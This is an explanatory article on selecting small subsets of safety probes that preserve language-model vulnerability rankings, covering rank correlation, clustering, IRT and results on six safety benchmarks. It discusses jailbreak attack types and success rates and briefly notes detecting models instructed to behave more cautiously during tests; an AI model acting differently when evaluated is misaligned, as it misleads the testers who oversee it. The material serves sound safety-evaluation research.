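# Choosing small subsets of safety probes that preserve model vulnerability rankings

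## Probe suites, vulnerability rankings and what a subset must preserve

Companies that build large language models and outside researchers test the models for unsafe behaviour, often by sending them prompts and checking the responses. Some prompts ask outright for something harmful. Others are attacks that disguise the request so that the model doesn't refuse. A probe is one such prompt, or one scripted interaction, together with a rule for deciding whether the model's response was unsafe. A probe suite is the full collection of probes. Testers run a suite on many models and rank the models by how often they fail. Full suites are big, so people often run a small subset of the probes and hope to reach the same conclusions.

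The word "probe" has other uses. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source program that scans language models for weaknesses. Each of its probes is a module aimed at one kind of vulnerability and may send thousands of prompts in a run, so one garak probe can contain thousands of single-prompt probes. Researchers who study the inner workings of models use the word for a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations.

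### From single responses to a ranking

A judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another language model, labels each response safe or unsafe. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) represents the judge as a function J(R; P), which takes a response R and the prompt P that produced it and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it didn't. Some judges are crude. A few of garak's, for example, only search the response for strings such as "successfully jailbroken".

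The labels go into a response matrix, which AIMS Lab, a group at Stanford, defines as a table with one row per model and one column per test item. Each entry records how that model did on that item. AIMS Lab's published *Anthropic Red Team* matrix, for example, has 81 models and 995 prompts, all taken from conversations in which people were trying to make a model misbehave. A model's failure rate is the number of unsafe entries in its row divided by the number of probes. This is called the attack success rate when the probes are attacks. The vulnerability ranking orders the models by failure rate.

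In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) coded the table the other way round, entering 1 for a safe response, so their "safety score" is one minus the failure rate. Where a judge gave graded marks, they counted a response as safe only if it got the top mark. A slight lapse and a complete set of dangerous instructions therefore both become 0, and later analysis of the table can't distinguish them.

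Judges make mistakes, and the mistakes reach the ranking. Suppose a model truly fails on a share α of the probes. The judge flags a share TPR of its unsafe responses (the true positive rate) and, wrongly, a share FPR of its safe ones (the false positive rate). The measured failure rate is then, on average,

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's responses, yet the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. Those rates fit a judge that wrongly flags 16% of one system's safe responses and 30% of the other's. Judge error also affects current suites. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, found that their language-model judges tended to mark safe responses as unsafe.

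Researchers normally grade a subset by comparing its ranking with the full suite's ranking, which includes any distortion the judge introduced. A subset that reproduces the full ranking perfectly therefore reproduces that distortion too.

### What a full run costs

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a general safety benchmark as well as its jailbreak benchmark. *AILuminate* (2025) describes two sets of 12,000 prompts, one for practice and one for official testing, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard category. In an attack suite, each added technique can add a new version of every prompt. Maple and colleagues started with 264 prompts, 24 for each of eleven hazards, and rewrote them using twelve attack techniques. Applying every technique to every prompt would give 3,168 attack prompts per model.

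Testers also usually run more than one suite. Spagliardi and colleagues estimate that a full evaluation on modern safety benchmarks takes on the order of 100,000 responses. The six benchmarks they studied total 19,902 prompts per model, so testing five models produces about that many responses. Their response matrices cover 29 to 82 models, depending on the benchmark, and hold about 950,000 entries in all.

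How much money a smaller subset saves depends heavily on the kind of probe. Two of the six benchmarks are multiple-choice, and Spagliardi and colleagues ran 29 models on those themselves, collecting roughly 370,000 responses in a day for about $100, so a subset would save little there. Free-text answers cost more because a judge has to read each one, and human judges are expensive. Interactive testing costs even more. In the setup that *N-GLARE* (2025) uses as its baseline, one model attacks the model under test and another judges the replies, and the token count grows with the number of attack targets, the turns per session and the length of each turn. Developers who want to test every new version of a model pay these costs repeatedly. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend their methods for repeated or costly evaluations, and suggest running the full benchmark when the job is small or one-off.

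### Three conclusions from one table

A response matrix for a full suite can support three different conclusions: the order of the models from least to most vulnerable, each model's failure rate, and each model's failure modes, meaning the distinct kinds of unsafe behaviour it shows. One probe may be enough to reveal a failure mode, or many probes may reveal the same one.

Different people need different conclusions from a probe suite. A company choosing between two models needs only their order. A regulator who wants fewer than 5% of responses to be unsafe needs the unsafe response rate, because a rank of third out of twenty doesn't show whether a model meets that limit. An engineer who has to fix the model needs a list of its failures.

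Producing the list is also the oldest of these aims. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses, traditionally produced qualitative information, and that much of it still serves to show that a system can do a particular bad thing. Derczynski and colleagues argue that discovery should be the goal of security testing for language models. Their tool logs every prompt and response where the target failed and groups results by type of vulnerability.

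Exact failure rates determine the ranking of models, but approximate rates may not. If two models fail on 30% and 31% of probes, an error of one percentage point in each estimate can swap them. The ranking doesn't determine the rates, since it can be the same whether the worst model fails on 2% of probes or 90%. Neither the rates nor the ranking determines the list of a model's failure modes, because two models can both fail on a tenth of the suite and have no failure mode in common.

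A subset may therefore preserve one of these conclusions and lose the others, and even a full suite may not support them all equally well. Maple and colleagues published an overall grade for each of their eight models but withheld the results by hazard. They wanted to report margins of error with such sensitive results, but could not estimate them reliably with 24 starting prompts per hazard and a judge whose error rate was still above target.

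### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Most research on subsets focuses on the order of the models, partly because there are standard measures for comparing two rankings. The most common are Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau, which both equal 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

Spearman's rho works from the distance each model moves. Let n be the number of models and d the difference between a model's rank on the full suite and its rank on the subset. If no two models tie, the formula in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Spearman coefficient of rank correlation* is

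ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where the sum runs over all the models. Squaring makes one long move count for more than several short ones.

Kendall's tau works from pairs. Take every possible pair of models and call a pair discordant if the full suite and the subset put its two members in opposite orders. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, use the form

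τ = 1 − 2C / (n(n − 1)/2)

where C is the number of discordant pairs and n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs altogether.

Suppose a subset ranks four models correctly except that it swaps the middle two. Two models each move by one place, so Σd² = 2 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. One pair out of six is discordant, so Kendall's τ = 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. Because the same mistake produces different values, a τ from one paper is not directly comparable with a ρ from another.

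Both numbers are also unreliable when there are few models. If two rankings of ten models are unrelated, rho averages zero but has a standard deviation of one third, so a moderately high value can occur by chance.

Ties need some care, and small subsets produce a lot of them. With k probes, a plain failure rate can take only k + 1 values, so three probes can sort any number of models into at most four groups. For Spearman, MathWorld gives the general definition as the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks, which still works when tied models share an average rank. For Kendall, the usual fix is a variant called tau-b, the default in SciPy, a widely used scientific software library:

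τ_b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U))

P is the number of pairs ordered the same way in both rankings, Q is the number ordered in opposite ways, T is the number tied only in one ranking, and U is the number tied only in the other.

Both coefficients depend only on how the failure rates order the models, not on the rates themselves. To check the rates, Yauney and colleagues describe a separate measure, the mean estimation error, which is the gap between a model's score on the subset and its score on the full benchmark, averaged over models. There is no equally standard measure of what share of the listed failure modes a subset retains.

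### Source models, target models and two kinds of subset

Testers usually choose a subset using results from models that have already faced the full suite, which Yauney and colleagues call the source models. The target models are the ones that testers will judge by the subset alone. Keeping the two groups separate is important because a subset chosen to reproduce the ranking of certain models will tend to look good on those same models.

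Spagliardi and colleagues therefore set aside ten models at random, chose the subset using the rest, measured agreement on the ten, and averaged the results over 70 to 100 random splits. A random split is probably an easier test than real use, in which the target model is often newer than every source model. Some earlier studies split the models by family or release date instead.

A fixed subset is chosen once and used for every target model. A preset is a fixed subset, or some other reduced setting, that a tool or benchmark offers for routine use. An adaptive method picks each model's next probe based on that model's answers so far, as some computerised exams do with students. Adaptive testing can give more information per probe, but two models may then answer quite different questions, so the tester needs a statistical model of the probes to put their results on one scale. Either kind should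 beat a random baseline, which is a subset of the same size drawn by chance.

### Four models and ten probes

A small example shows how much the three conclusions can differ. Four models, A to D, are tested on a suite of ten probes, and a cross marks an unsafe response.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Full suite | Subset {3, 5, 7} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
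| A | | | | | | | | | | ✗ | 10% | 0% |
| B | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | | | | | | | | 30% | 33% |
| C | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | | | | | | 50% | 67% |
| D | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | | | | 70% | 100% |

A tester who runs only probes 3, 5 and 7 ranks the models A, B, C, D, which is the correct order. Every rank difference d is zero and no pair is discordant, so rho and tau are both 1. By the usual standard, this subset is perfect, and it uses 30% of the probes.

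The failure rates, however, change from 10, 30, 50 and 70% to 0, 33, 67 and 100%, a mean estimation error of 15 points. No subset smaller than the whole suite can give all four rates exactly with a plain average, because a rate of 10% needs at least ten probes.

The subset preserves the list of failure modes least well. Model A fails only probe 10, which the tester never ran, so A appears to have no failures. Suppose probes 1 to 7 all test for one kind of behaviour, such as helping with fraud, and probe 10 tests for another, such as encouraging self-harm. Then A is the only one of the four models that encourages self-harm, yet someone who trusted the subset would pick A to avoid that behaviour.

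The ranking survived because probe 3 separates A from B, probe 5 separates B from C, and probe 7 separates C from D. These probes have high discrimination, meaning they sharply separate safer models from less safe ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of a test that draws harmful output from a risky model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. One clean result on this test provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean results on prompts that succeed 0.1% of the time on the risky model and 0.05% of the time on the acceptable one. A test that succeeds 90% of the time on both kinds of model has the same attack success rate against risky models, but a clean result on it provides no evidence about which kind is being tested.

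The safest model fails probe 10 and the three less safe models pass it, so a selection method that rewards agreement with the overall ranking would tend to drop it. The method would probably also drop probes 8 and 9, which don't help rank these four models because none of them fails either probe, although a fifth model might.

Other subsets lose different information. Probes 1, 2 and 3 rank A first but leave B, C and D tied at 100%, giving a rho of 0.77 and a tau-b of 0.71. Probes 3 and 10 together reveal every failure mode each model has (fraud for B, C and D, and self-harm for A), but they cannot rank the models because all four have a failure rate of 50%.

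Ten invented probes can't show how often this happens. Real suites have hundreds or thousands of probes, many of them near-duplicates, and a subset of fifty might well catch most of what matters. When testers cut a real suite down, which does the subset preserve, the order of the models, their failure rates or the list of their failure modes, and under what conditions?

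## How a subset is chosen from earlier results

What a subset preserves depends largely on the rule the tester used to choose it. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of the field, includes a method only if it recovers the full suite's score, its ranking or a decision about which model to pick, so a method for preserving the list of failure modes would not qualify.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) distinguishes selection, which is choosing the subset, from prediction, which is estimating a target model's full score from its results on the subset. The estimate can be a plain average or come from a more elaborate method. Researchers built most selection and prediction methods for capability benchmarks, whose response matrices record correct and incorrect answers. The same steps apply to safety, with safe responses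 in place of correct answers.

### Random and stratified samples

The simplest rule uses no earlier results. The tester draws k of the suite's N probes uniformly at random and uses the failure rate on those k to estimate the rate on the full suite. If a model fails on a share p of the full suite, the standard error is about √(p(1 − p)/k), which is 6.5 percentage points when k is 50 and p is 30%.

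When k probes are chosen at random from a suite of N, each has a k/N chance of being included, whatever it tests. If only one probe in a suite of 1,000 reveals some failure mode, a random subset of 50 has a 5% chance of including it, while some more sophisticated selection rules would never include it.

In stratified sampling, the tester draws the same number of probes from each of the suite's own categories. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) describes the numbers as differing by at most one. If the full score counts every probe equally and the categories differ in size, the tester has to reweight the results, because equal draws give small categories too much influence.

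Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *EffiEval*, object that stratified sampling can miss sparse categories. Drawing the same number of probes from each category avoids this only if the subset has at least as many probes as there are categories. AIR-Bench 2024 has 314 categories, the most of the six safety benchmarks that Spagliardi and colleagues studied, so a subset of 50 probes would miss at least 264 of them. Drawing equally also does not help capture rare kinds of behaviour within a broad category.

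### Anchor Points: letting one probe stand for many

*Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) reports that for many pairs of test examples, the more confident a language model is of the right answer to one, the more confident it tends to be on the other. Running both examples therefore adds little information.

To use their method, a tester needs at least ten source models and each model's confidence in the correct answer to every example. The tester computes the correlation r between each pair of examples across the source models and treats 1 − r as the distance between them. K-medoids, a standard clustering procedure, then picks k examples, called anchors, that minimize the total distance from every example to its nearest anchor. Each anchor gets a weight proportional to the number of examples nearest to it, and a target model's score is the weighted average of its results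 on the anchors. In a second version, the tester also fits a line from each anchor to each example in its cluster and uses it to estimate the target model's result on the examples that were not run.

Spagliardi and colleagues correlate 0/1 labels rather than confidence in the correct option, because confidence is often unavailable for closed models and a free-text reply to a harmful request has no correct option.

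In the four-model table, this method groups probes 1 to 3, probes 4 and 5, and probes 6 and 7, because the columns within each group are identical. Probe 10, which only the safest model fails, forms its own group. Probes 8 and 9 give the same result for every model, so no correlation can be computed for them and the tester has to set them aside. The four anchors, one from each group, get weights in the ratio 3 : 2 : 2 : 1. If the tester then counts probes 8 and 9 as passed by every model, the estimated failure rates are exactly 10, 30, 50 and 70%, the same as on the full suite.

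With only three anchors, K-medoids still keeps probe 10, because its column is so unlike the others that leaving it out would add more to the total distance than leaving out any other group. Keeping it introduces a tie into the ranking, either between B and C or between C and D.

A probe that is unlike the others is less likely to be selected from a large suite. The distance 1 − r is at most 2, so leaving out one such probe adds at most 2 to the total distance, while leaving two hundred near-duplicates without a close anchor can add far more.

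### DISCO: keeping the probes that divide the models

*DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) scores each probe by how much the source models disagree on it and keeps the k highest-scoring probes, without clustering. The paper argues that a subset doesn't need to represent the suite.

The justification is a short theorem about a source model chosen at random. The information that the model's answer to one probe gives about its overall score equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the models' predictions, which is the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. The more the models disagree, the larger this divergence is. The theorem assumes that no two models have the same overall score. It also covers only one probe at a time, so it does not account for cases where two very informative probes carry the same information.

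For 0/1 labels, Spagliardi and colleagues replace the divergence with

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

where p is the share of source models that respond safely. With logarithms to base 2, H is 1 bit when the models split evenly and zero when they all agree. In the four-model table, probes 4 and 5 come first with 1 bit each, although their columns are identical and the second adds nothing. Probes 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 10 then tie at 0.81 bits. Entropy depends on how many models fail a probe and not on which ones, so this rule has no special bias against probe 10. It does have a bias against rarity. With 80 source models, a probe that one of them fails scores about 0.10 bits, far behind a probe that half of them fail.

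To predict a target model's full score, Rubinstein and colleagues join its raw outputs on the subset into one long list, called its signature, and compress it. One version then averages the full scores of the source models with the most similar signatures. This average can't fall outside the range of the source models' scores, so a target much less safe than any source model would look no worse than the worst of them.

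### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who answered different questions. It gives each model a single number, its ability θ, which on a safety suite means its general tendency to respond safely. Each probe has two numbers. The difficulty b is the ability at which a model has an even chance of responding safely, and the discrimination a is how steeply that chance rises around b. The two-parameter model combines them:

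P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

P is the probability that a model with ability θ responds safely to the probe. If a = 2 and b = 1, a model responds safely 12% of the time if its ability is 0, 50% if it is 1, and 88% if it is 2.

The tester fits the model by finding the values of θ, a and b that best explain the source models' response matrix. This is harder for language models than for students because there are thousands of probes and perhaps a hundred models. If every source model above some ability passes a probe and every source model below it fails, the best-fitting value of a for that probe is infinite.

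Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, measured how much of the fitted discrimination is noise. They split results from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks into two halves by model and fitted each half separately. They then took the 25 probes with the highest discrimination in one half and compared their discrimination in the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, those probes kept only 28% of their discrimination. Adding prior distributions that pull extreme values towards the middle raised the figure to 68%. Choosing the most discriminating probes therefore partly selects for noise, especially when there are few source models.

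Fisher information measures how much one response to a probe narrows down θ:

I = a²P(1 − P)

Information adds up across probes, and the standard error of the estimated ability is about one over the square root of the total. For a probe with a = 2, the information is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.0 if the model has an even chance of passing, but only 4 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.04, if it passes 99% of the time. Getting the standard error down to 0.25 takes a total of 16, which means 16 even-chance probes or about 400 that the model passes 99% of the time. Most of the reduction in the number of probes comes from this difference. However, choosing probes by information favors the even-chance ones, and a probe that a model fails 1% of the time may be just what a safety tester wants to find.

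Discrimination (a) matters even more than difficulty because it is squared in the information formula. A probe with a = 1 provides at most 0.25 units of information, a quarter of the maximum for a = 2.

### Adaptive tests and fixed subsets

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use this formula to run an adaptive test, and Spagliardi and colleagues apply the same procedure to safety:

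1. Start with an estimated ability of 0, the average.
2. Find the unused probe with the most information at the current estimate.
3. Send it to the model and judge the response.
4. Estimate the ability again from all the responses so far.
5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Suppose the opening probe has a = 2 and b = 0. With the standard normal prior that Spagliardi and colleagues use, a safe response raises the estimate to 0.52 and an unsafe one lowers it to −0.52. The next probe will usually have a difficulty near the new estimate and a high discrimination.

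No fixed subset can match this for every model. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a model improving on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, over a training run. The most informative questions were very easy at the start of the run and very hard by the end.

An adaptive test gives a safe model mostly hard probes, on the assumption that it would have passed the easy ones. Maia Polo and colleagues expect their IRT estimates to be worse for models that fail simple questions but answer complicated ones correctly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calculate how improbable a model's responses are given its estimated ability, and they flag models that fail easy probes while passing hard ones. In their experiments, this exposed models that they had told to be especially cautious during tests. However, the calculation can only use probes the model has answered, and an adaptive test gives a safe model few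 easy ones.

Spagliardi and colleagues also use information to build fixed subsets. One rule adds up each probe's information over all the source models and keeps the k probes with the highest totals. Another, which they call marginal Fisher information, builds the subset one probe at a time. At each step it adds the probe that most reduces

Σ 1/√(total information about the model from the subset so far)

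where the sum runs over the source models. This is the sum of their standard errors.

The two rules can select different probes. For example, a tester might want to choose two of three probes to measure a weak model and a strong model. Probes X and Y each provide 1.0 unit of information about the weak model and 0.04 about the strong one. Probe Z provides 0.04 about the weak model and 0.8 about the strong one. The rule based on totals selects X and Y, which total 1.04 each against 0.84 for Z, but the strong model's standard error is then about 3.5, too large to be useful. The marginal rule selects X and then Z, and both standard errors are near 1. A third version of the rule also rotates through four bands of difficulty, so that the subset includes easy, medium and hard probes.

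### The tinyBenchmarks estimate

Maia Polo and colleagues use IRT differently, giving each model several abilities instead of one, so that a model can be strong in one area and weak in another. They then group the probes by their fitted parameters, keep the probe nearest the centre of each group and weight it by the group's size. The idea is the same as in Anchor Points, except that they represent each probe by a few fitted numbers instead of a long column of results.

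What is new is the prediction step, in which the fitted model fills in the blanks:

estimate = (results on the probes run + predicted P for the probes not run) / N

On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of about 14,000 questions, Maia Polo and colleagues ran 100. More than 99% of the terms in the sum are then predictions. To guard against a badly fitting model, they mix this estimate with the weighted average of the real results, giving the real results a share

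λ = B²/(V + B²)

where B is the estimated bias of the IRT predictions and V is the variance of the weighted average. The share grows when the predictions are poor or the subset is large. But nothing in either part of the mixture can register an unusual failure on a probe that the tester never ran. For that probe, the formula puts in the result to be expected of an ordinary model with the same abilities.

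### Relevance against redundancy

Rules that score probes one at a time can fill a subset with duplicates, as DISCO does with probes 4 and 5. To reduce this duplication, Bowyer and colleagues use a method from statistics called minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR). A probe's relevance is the mutual information between its results and the full scores across the source models, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Its redundancy is its average mutual information with the probes already in the subset. The tester starts with the most relevant probe, then repeatedly adds the one with the highest ratio of relevance to redundancy. Bowyer and colleagues got better results with this ratio than by subtracting redundancy from relevance.

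If the tester counts frequencies directly in the four-model table, the first choice is probe 4 or 5. Probes 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 10 then tie for second choice. If the tester picks probe 1, the third choice is probe 6 or 7, and the three probes together rank all four models correctly.

Probe 10 drops out because, measured by mutual information, it exactly duplicates probe 1, even though one tests for encouraging self-harm and the other for helping with fraud. Model A is the only model that fails probe 10 and the only one that passes probe 1, so the two probes have opposite results for every model, and mutual information ignores the direction of a relationship.

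For prediction, Bowyer and colleagues use ridge regression. It finds a constant w₀ and a weight for each chosen probe that minimise

‖y − (w₀ + Xw)‖² + c‖w‖²

Here y holds the source models' full scores, X holds their results on the subset, and the second term keeps the weights small, which helps when there are few source models. Kernel ridge regression, an extended version, also accounts for pairs of probes. Bowyer and colleagues found that it also improved predictions from subsets chosen by Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks.

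Regression weights can be negative, and on a safety suite this leads to an odd result. Suppose the tie had gone the other way and the subset were probes 4, 6 and 10. Leaving out the penalty term, the regression that fits the four source models is

predicted failure rate = 0.3 + 0.2x₄ + 0.2x₆ − 0.2x₁₀

where x is 1 for an unsafe response. Encouraging self-harm now lowers a model's predicted failure rate by 20 points. A new model that behaves like C but also encourages self-harm truly fails on 60% of the suite, and the formula gives it 30%. The regression has learned, correctly, that among these four models only the safest one fails probe 10. It will go on applying that lesson to models for which it is false.

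A cruder method is a surprisingly strong baseline. The tester draws 10,000 random subsets, fits a regression to each using three-quarters of the source models, and keeps the subset that best predicts the results of the remaining quarter.

### Choosing without performance data

Wang and colleagues consider it a mistake to choose probes by how earlier models scored on them, particularly by keeping those on which the models differ most. Their method, EffiEval, instead uses the neuron activations of one open model, called the indicator. The tester runs the indicator on every probe and counts a neuron as activated if it contributes more than a set amount to the output. EffiEval then repeatedly adds the probe that activates the most neurons not yet covered, stopping at k probes or when the subset covers, say, 80% of the neurons that the full suite activates. This greedy procedure is guaranteed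 to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best coverage possible with k probes. Software testers use much the same procedure to keep the tests that cover the most code.

The method doesn't use records of passes and failures, so probe 10 is as likely to be chosen as any other probe that activates new neurons. It is less clear whether neurons are a good stand-in for kinds of unsafe behaviour. The usual indicator was a Llama model, but Wang and colleagues had to replace it with a Qwen model on HellaSwag because Llama's safety restrictions badly hurt its performance. This problem could be worse on a safety suite, because an indicator that refuses nearly everything in the same few sentences might activate much the same neurons for very different probes.

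*Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) describes selecting a subset using only the text of the prompts, which is an option for a new suite that no model has been tested on yet.

### The probes that get thrown away

Methods that use earlier results discard, almost by design, probes on which all the source models agree. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues remove such probes before fitting anything. Spagliardi and colleagues remove any probe whose variance, p(1 − p), is 0.01 or less. With the 82 or fewer models in their study, this threshold removes only unanimous probes, but with a hundred models it would also remove every probe that exactly one model fails. According to *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026), the metabench method also excludes very easy questions and questions that correlate weakly with the total score.

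Removing unanimous probes doesn't change a ranking, because a probe that every model passes adds nothing to any model's failure count, and a probe that every model fails adds one to each count. In the four-model table, dropping probes 8 and 9 raises the four failure rates to 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5%, but the order stays the same.

Leaving out probes that every source model passes, or that every source model fails, makes the subset less useful for finding failures. If no source model fails a probe, a target model that fails it is the first to do so, which may be the most important result the suite could produce. A probe that every source model fails reveals a shared weakness, and without it the tester can't tell whether a new model still has that weakness.

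The other kind is the probe that mainly otherwise safe models fail, like probe 10. Its correlation with the total number of failures is −0.77, so a metabench-style filter would reject it. IRT usually rejects it too, but less directly. Spagliardi and colleagues use a prior that forces the discrimination a to be positive, so the predicted chance of a safe response must rise with ability. For probe 10 the chance falls, so the best available fit is a nearly flat line, with a close to zero. Because information depends on a², the probe then appears to provide almost none. If the fit gave a = 0.2, for example, its information could never exceed 0.01. Running the probe anyway would barely change the ability estimate, because each response is multiplied by a.

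Dropping one such probe also barely affects the ranking. In a suite of 1,000 probes, it can change a failure rate by only 0.1 percentage points, which could reorder only models that were almost tied. There is even a good reason to drop it, since Hofmann and colleagues found that many questions with low discrimination had the wrong answer marked as correct. On a safety suite, a judge that mistook one model's careful refusal for compliance would produce the same column as probe 10. The response matrix alone doesn't show whether an unusual failure is real or a judging error, so somebody has to read the response.

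For a tester looking for failures, leaving probes out is a bigger drawback with a preset than with random samples. If the tester draws a new random 5% of the suite for each of twenty runs, any given probe has a 64% chance of being run at least once. If the tester repeats a preset that omits the probe, it is never run, and everyone else who uses that preset misses it too.

The argument that ranking is safe also depends on such probes being rare. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single underlying ability explained only 47% of the variation between models across their eight benchmarks, while three explained 77%. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, tended to do badly on a benchmark that tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77). If a tester put all these probes into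 one suite with one ability scale, a whole benchmark could behave like probe 10. Both groups avoid this by fitting each benchmark separately, but that doesn't handle differences among probes within a benchmark.

A probe's discrimination can also vary with the models tested and the language used. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that their fitted values apply only to the models they had. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the same school mathematics problems in different languages and found an average correlation of only 0.10 between the discriminations fitted in one language and in another. Safety probes may behave differently, but a probe that discriminates poorly in English could discriminate well in Japanese.

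### Attacks that work and attacks that help

Changing the objective can change which subset is chosen, even when the candidates stay the same. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, asked which attacks are most useful for making a model safer. They first measured the success rates of ten types of attack against an undefended Llama-3-8B model. Then, for each type, they built a defence by putting examples of that attack in the model's context, and measured how safe the defended model was.

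The two rankings hardly agreed, with a Spearman's rho of 0.215 and a Kendall's tau of 0.190.

| Type of attack | Success rate, undefended | Rank by success | Safety score of defence | Rank by defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 62% | 1 | 0.846 | 7 |
| Refusal suppression | 27% | 2 | 0.904 | 1 |
| Roleplay | 0% | 9 | 0.890 | 2 |

Roleplay never succeeded against this model, so it looks like probes 8 and 9, and a tester choosing by success rate would have dropped it. Yet it produced the second-best defence. The evidence is thin because it comes from one model, one kind of defence and ten attacks. With so few attacks, a rho of 0.2 is compatible with no relationship or with a moderate one. The defence scores are also close, with only 0.058 between first and seventh place.

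Choosing several attacks together is harder, because two attacks may expose the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues give each attack a credit based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of attacks, v(S) is the safety score of a defence built from the attacks in S, and the sum runs over every set that doesn't include attack i. The result is the average improvement from adding attack i, over all possible orders of adding the attacks.

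Even choosing attacks by this credit doesn't find the best group. Zhou and colleagues tested selection methods on 90 simulated problems, measuring how far each method closed the gap between an average random group and the best possible group. For groups of three to nine attacks, choosing those with the highest exact credit closed 61 to 69% of the gap. Repeatedly adding whichever attack most improved the current group, as the marginal information rule does with probes, closed 83 to 85%. The simulations deliberately included overlapping and complementary attacks, which favours methods that evaluate the whole group.

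A test on a real model, Ministral-3-8B, gave a similar result. The score combined resistance to attacks with willingness to answer harmless questions, and the undefended model scored 0.196. A defence built from the two most successful attacks scored 0.572, slightly below the average of 0.618 for five randomly chosen pairs. Replacing one of the two attacks raised the score to 0.854. A defence built from the four most successful attacks did much better than the one built from the top two, scoring 0.861. The four attacks chosen by Zhou and colleagues' method scored 0.940, and three of them were also among the four most successful.

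## Results on six safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues ran the most direct test of these methods on safety data, comparing one adaptive test, five rules for building a fixed subset and two random baselines on six benchmarks. They scored each method by Spearman's rho between the ranking of ten held-out models on the subset and their ranking on the full benchmark, averaged over random splits.

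The six benchmarks differ in content and format. AIR-Bench 2024 has prompts for 314 risk categories, and Anthropic Red Team consists of attacks written by people. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests mostly contain direct harmful requests. SafetyBench and WMDP (Bio) are multiple-choice. SafetyBench covers seven areas of safety, and WMDP (Bio) covers biology that could help someone build a bioweapon. A correct answer on WMDP counts as unsafe, so a model ranks as safer if it answers fewer questions correctly.

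The table gives each method's rho at the smallest subset size where the adaptive test reached 0.90. On SafetyBench, the adaptive test did not reach 0.90 at any size Spagliardi and colleagues tried, up to a little over 3,000 probes.

| Suite | Models | Probes | Subset | Adaptive | Marginal information | Anchor Points | DISCO | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
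| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively chosen probes per model were enough for a rho of 0.91, with 99.9% fewer probes than the full suite. With 38 random probes, rho was 0.93 and the reduction was 99.3%. Adaptive selection therefore spared the tester at most 32 prompts per model. It also first requires full results from the source models, which on AIR-Bench means about 410,000 judged responses from 72 models. Spagliardi and colleagues took these from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run at Stanford, so they did not have to collect them.

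Probe selection made more difference on Anthropic Red Team, where random subsets needed roughly 260 probes to match the adaptive test. On SimpleSafetyTests, random subsets needed about 63 of the 100 probes, but that suite is small enough to run in full.

### Why the savings differ

An adaptive test selects the few probes that separate models sharply, so it should help most on benchmarks where discrimination varies most from probe to probe. Spagliardi and colleagues measured this spread with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). It was 0.46 for SimpleSafetyTests, 0.61 for HarmBench, 0.69 for Anthropic Red Team, 0.92 for AIR-Bench, 0.93 for SafetyBench and 0.97 for WMDP.

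These figures predict the results poorly. The adaptive test beat random selection by 0.16 on SimpleSafetyTests, which has the least variation, but lost to it by a wide margin on SafetyBench, which has nearly the most.

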